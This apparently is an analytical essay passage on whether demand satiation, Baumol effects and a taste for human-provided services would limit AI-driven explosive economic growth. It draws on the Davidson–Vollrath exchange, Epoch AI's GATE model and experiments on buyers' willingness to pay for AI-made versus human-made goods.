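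AI could speed up that process. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model raise productivity across all tasks at once, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. As a slow task takes up more spending, the reward for automating it rises. But inventors had the same incentive during the decades Jones and Tonetti's numbers cover, so the objection holds only if AI is better than past inventors at solving the hard cases. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes the timing and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

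### The argument over GATE

Vollrath's passage about products A and B also came up in a dispute over GATE, a growth model from the research institute Epoch AI. Potlogea and Ho report that under GATE's default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating 50–70%. By contrast, Jones and Tonetti calculate a total gain of 19% from infinitely automating a third of the economy, but they hold everything else fixed, while GATE includes the reinvestment of extra output. GATE also has bottlenecks between tasks, and users can adjust their strength.

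The LessWrong post *On Not Feeling the AGI* praised the GATE model for taking advanced AI seriously and listed common objections to its forecasts. The commenter nostalgebraist replied that the list left out the most convincing one, the Baumol effect, and quoted Vollrath at length. GATE distinguishes many tasks in production but has only one consumer good, so spending can't shift from fast-improving products to slow-improving ones. The commenter argued that the same simplification would have led forecasters to expect explosive growth from farm machinery or computer chips.

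Another commenter answered that explosive growth requires only enough progress in each sector that might hold back the rest, not equal progress everywhere. If the world had 100,000 times as many workers, and the new ones consumed nothing and needed no office space, they could work on every sector at once and the economy would surely grow very fast. The commenter added that someone in a farming society with almost no growth could have used the Baumol argument to dismiss 3% growth as impossible.

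The comparison with farming societies is fair but limited. The Baumol effect doesn't set the growth rate of the slowest product, and the world reached 3% growth because activities that had barely improved for centuries, including farming, began to improve. But past acceleration doesn't show that AI will speed up today's slow activities to 30% a year. Nostalgebraist's criticism of GATE is also still valid, because a model with one consumer good can't show how much difference those activities would make.

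Both commenters would probably accept that a lot can change even when growth is slow. Nostalgebraist called explosive growth a poor proxy for whether AI transforms the economy, and Coey (2025) argues that a Baumol slowdown is compatible with very large gains in living standards. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* goes further, arguing that partial automation could produce a temporary boom even if the slowest task determines long-run growth.

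## How rich the world could become before demand slows growth

Davidson accepted in his emails that demand made 30% growth less likely, but he didn't think it ruled that growth out. His replies concern satiation, the point at which a person wants no more of a product, however cheap it is. Most households, for example, reach it with their first refrigerator. For Vollrath to be right, people would have to reach that point with nearly everything that machines make well, and do so before the economy could grow explosively.

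### Catching up with the United States

Davidson pointed out that average world income is about a sixth of the US average. If AI let the rest of the world catch up, gross world product would rise sixfold, and people would presumably want the extra goods, because Americans already buy them. Vollrath called this a good counter-argument. Even if he was right that demand would slow growth, he wrote, the effect might be small while billions of people were still acquiring what rich countries have.

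He added that at 30% growth everyone would soon be rich enough for demand to matter, then said this might still be 100 years away. Those two remarks imply very different growth rates. At 30% a year, output grows sixfold in about seven years, a thousandfold in 26, and about 250-billion-fold in 100. It would take a century only if growth stayed much closer to today's 3%, which would multiply output by 19 in that time.

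Catching up could therefore sustain 30% annual growth for about seven years. That meets the definition of explosive growth in Davidson's main text but not the one in his appendix, which requires more than ten years. It would also be much faster than China's catch-up, the best-known so far. According to Davidson, China's economy grew an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018. At that pace, a sixfold rise takes about 20 years.

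People in poor countries would also need the money to buy what they want. The economist Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects rising incomes to let rich countries cope with automation but is more worried about countries that depend on producing commodities for richer ones. If robots take over that work, billions of people could still want refrigerators but be unable to pay for them.

### What billionaires buy

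Davidson also noted that some people already have 10 to 1,000 times the average US income. Raising everyone to their level would multiply gross world product by 60 to 6,000, which would take 16 to 33 years at 30% growth a year.

Vollrath thought this comparison supported his own view. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has roughly 60,000 times Vollrath's wealth but does not own 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Most of his income goes into investments, which Vollrath described as "not part of GDP". Much of the rest probably goes on deliberately labor-intensive goods, such as a suit of yarn hand-spun by Peruvian villagers, and labor productivity in making these is very low.

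The remark about investment is right when Bezos buys shares from another investor, because nobody has produced anything. But GDP includes a warehouse or data center that a company builds, so a billionaire who has run out of things to consume can still speed up growth. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this point in an interview with Imas and Philip Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI. Mark Zuckerberg could take his money out of Meta and spend it, but he would rather have the company build more data centers.

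Trammell replied that people who always want more capital will save more than others and eventually own most of the wealth. Imas objected that past magnates spent money on libraries and eventually died, and that returns on investment would fall once most people had enough. Trammell agreed that heirs and foundations have usually dispersed such fortunes. That might change if people lived much longer or, as Patel suggested, left their money to trusts designed to keep it growing.

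Davidson still didn't see why consumption couldn't rise 10,000-fold if everyone bought what Bezos buys. Vollrath responded with an example economy of 99 ordinary people and one Bezos. Each ordinary person consumes one unit of goods, which takes one unit of inputs to make. Bezos consumes 10,000 units of goods, each of which takes two units of inputs to make. Together, the 100 people consume 10,099 units of goods made with 20,099 units of inputs, so productivity (goods per unit of input) is just over one half. If all 100 people consumed like Bezos, they would need 2,000,000 units of inputs to make 1,000,000 units of goods, and productivity would fall to exactly one half.

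But Davidson defines explosive growth in terms of output, which rises 99-fold in this example. Vollrath noted that productivity would fall further with more ordinary people at the start. Even so, it could never fall by more than half. With a million ordinary people and one Bezos, productivity would fall from 0.99 to 0.5 while output rose about 9,900-fold.

The real obstacle is the almost 100-fold rise in inputs that the original example requires. Human workers could not supply that increase, but robots might. If inputs grew 30% a year, they would reach that level in under 18 years. Vollrath doubted that anyone would want to use so many resources on llama-hair suits. He also worried that productivity in these goods might never improve, because the point of them is that they are made unproductively. That depends on whether buyers would accept yarn spun by a robot.

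Today's billionaires may also be a poor guide to what everyone would buy. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell observes that the rich seem to have spent more than the poor on handmade goods and human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share they spend on performers is still close to zero. In the interview with Patel, he imagines a Mongolian long ago predicting that people would soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, inventors came up with new things to buy.

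### Weapons and medicine

Vollrath accepted Davidson's point about military rivals as an example of substitution, but rivalry is also a separate reason for demand to keep growing. A country's demand for weapons depends on how many its rivals have, so it has no obvious limit. The weapons would count toward GWP even if the arms race left everyone worse off.

Davidson makes a broader version of this argument in his report. If machines did everything except the work that people want humans to do, spending on automated tasks would shrink toward zero as they got cheaper. He doubts that everyone would let this happen, because those tasks include military technology and the control of resources, and whoever stopped paying for them would lose power. If a large enough constant fraction of output went to automated tasks instead, growth could still be explosive.

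For growth to keep accelerating, rivalry would have to absorb far more of the economy than it does now. If machines also do all the research and φ is −2.1, the threshold from the formula Y = A × K^α is 0.68, so automated tasks would have to keep about 68% of spending, although a smaller share could still support a temporary boom. In peacetime, most countries spend only a few percent of their output on defense.

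Davidson's last question was about robots that could mine raw materials and build factories to make more robots, without human help. He assumed that the robots would be no use for haircuts or massages, and that extra robot butlers would get in the way. People might build enough robots for their immediate needs and then stop, or they might build huge numbers to do medical research.

Vollrath could imagine people endlessly building robots that improve their health. People eventually have enough cars and refrigerators, and Vollrath wrote that he won't always want more butlers either. But people will probably always want better health, even if the gains are tiny. Their demand for it might even accelerate, because a comfortable life is more worth prolonging.

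This is his most important concession about demand, because a single product without a satiation point gives people a reason to keep building robots. Suppose medical research starts at 1% of world output and grows 40% a year at constant prices, while the rest of the economy doesn't grow. It would be as large as the rest of the economy in about 14 years, and total output would be growing more than 30% a year about three years later.

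People want only so much of a given treatment. Imas told Patel that people wouldn't buy much more insulin if it got cheaper. Demand for research can therefore be endless only if new treatments keep arriving. Davidson lists physical experiments among the things that might slow growth, and more robots wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

### Things people want from other people

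Vollrath's "pet prediction" was that rapid productivity growth would lead people back to traditional methods, and that they would make things by hand and use the inefficiency as a selling point. He called this pure speculation, though he saw hints of it already. He also thought people would turn down some innovations. For example, he didn't want dinner with his wife at a nice restaurant to be any faster.

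Imas makes a similar prediction about what he calls the relational sector, where part of the value comes from the person providing the product. This sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts. In a 2022 US survey, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the gap was much wider for in-person dining, entertainment and education. Imas also cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices.

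But Imas doesn't expect people to run out of wants. He argues that people enjoy having what others can't have. Because that pleasure depends on comparison, it is hard to satisfy fully, so spending on human services could keep growing long after people had enough machine-made goods.

How far total output could rise depends on the share of tasks for which people insist on humans. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate this with a formula equivalent to the one for the ceiling set by a stagnant product. If the share is 5–10% and σ is 0.7, which they consider realistic, output could still rise by a factor of roughly a thousand to ten thousand. If the share is 25% and σ is one third, output could rise eightfold. They say that even this would produce explosive growth if it happened in less than a decade. An eightfold rise averages only 23% a year over ten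 years, and would have to happen within eight years to average 30%. But their definition only requires GWP to exceed its previous maximum by 30% in one year.

Even their pessimistic share of 25% may be too low. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans in relational work, about 30% of the US labor force. At 30%, the ceiling would be about six times current output if σ is one third and 55 times if σ is 0.7. But people in these jobs also do a lot that nobody needs a human for. Imas gives the example of doctors, who fill out insurance documents and call pharmaceutical companies.

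These ceilings also assume that human buyers determine what the economy produces. Davidson's reply that tastes differ applies here, because a group that didn't care whether humans provided its goods and services could keep growing. Erdil and Besiroglu add that AIs might one day own property and buy things themselves, and might have no preference for human work.

### What people pay for a human touch

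People tend to rate creative work lower when they think a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites several experiments in which people rated the same paintings lower when they were labeled as AI-made. In one, ratings fell even though participants said they couldn't tell human and AI works apart. ProMarket (2026) describes research in which listeners enjoyed and even preferred AI-generated songs, but their preferences shifted when they learned where the songs came from.

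It is less clear that people will pay more for human work. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by either a human or an AI. The AI label lowered their ratings of the story, but it did not reduce the time they spent reading or the money and work they were willing to give to finish reading it.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, ran a larger test with 1,025 people. Some participants designed simple computer games with help from an AI coding agent, and an AI designed other games alone. Buyers then said how much of their own money they would pay to play each game instead of a basic version. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the participants' games. Games by creative professionals also sold for less than the AI's.

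Across the studies, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know whether a human or an AI had designed the game and 6.0 cents when they did, which is not a significant difference. Buyers paid no more for human games even when told that the money would go to the designer. This is evidence against Vollrath's prediction, but only for cheap games that people played for about a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that the result may not extend to markets with superstars, such as music and books, or to cases where the buyer knows the maker.

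Other evidence suggests that people prefer human work. Fortune (2026) reports that one in six 3D models uploaded to the marketplace CGTrader was AI-generated, but these made up only 2.6% of sales and earned $1 of every $90 in revenue. On these figures, they sold for less than half the average price, but buyers may have just found them worse. An experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel tests the taste for human work more directly. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made art print by 44%, but that of an AI-generated print by only 21%.

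Vollrath's argument requires people to spend a growing share of their income on human work as they become many times richer, not just to pay a premium for some goods. None of these experiments can show whether people would do so. The experiments also test products, whereas the strongest cases for human providers are probably services such as childcare and therapy. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs are relational. He suggests asking people what they would pay to keep a human in a single task, such as a doctor delivering a diagnosis.

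### A boom before the slowdown

Even if human services eventually dominate spending, they might do so too late to prevent explosive growth. Davidson gives the example of human carers. In the long run, most of GDP might go to them, and improvements elsewhere would hardly matter. But while they are still a small part of the economy, the rest could grow extremely fast.

Suppose human services start at 10% of spending and their supply never grows, while the output of everything else rises 50% a year. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 0.5, total output grows 43% in the first year and growth stays above 30% for four years. By the tenth year growth has fallen below 7%, and human services account for 87% of spending. Vollrath would be right about where the economy ends up, but growth would still have been explosive for a time, at least by the definition in Davidson's main text.

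Vollrath came close to accepting such a boom when he discussed Bezos. He was sure that productivity would eventually "max out", but he didn't know whether this would happen at 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 times today's level, and he thought the limit could be decades or centuries away. In the example above, output can rise at most tenfold. If human services started at 1% of spending instead, output could rise at most a hundredfold, and growth would stay above 30% for ten years.

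Growth toward a distant limit could still be slow. Productivity would take about 18 years to rise 100-fold at 30% a year, but 48 years at 10% and 156 years at 3%. Vollrath could therefore combine a high limit with near-zero odds of explosive growth if he expected AI to raise productivity slowly. He instead defended his odds by arguing that demand would hold output back *because* productivity was growing so fast. A limit at 100 times today's level might not have that effect until well into a boom.

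Vollrath's 20% chance of explosive productivity growth makes his near-zero odds of explosive output growth harder to defend. If the 20% refers to the whole economy, it already accounts for spending shifting toward products that improve slowly, so only a fall in inputs could stop output from exploding too. The near-zero odds are more plausible if the 20% refers only to the products that AI improves most.

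The way statisticians measure output might offer a better defense. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technological progress could in principle speed up by many orders of magnitude with little change in real GDP growth. Measured growth could then stay low even if people never stopped wanting more, though Vollrath didn't make this argument in his review.

Vollrath gave his near-zero estimate in his written answers, before the emails in which he accepted Davidson's points about poor countries, weapons and health. He didn't offer a new number, and Davidson didn't ask for one.
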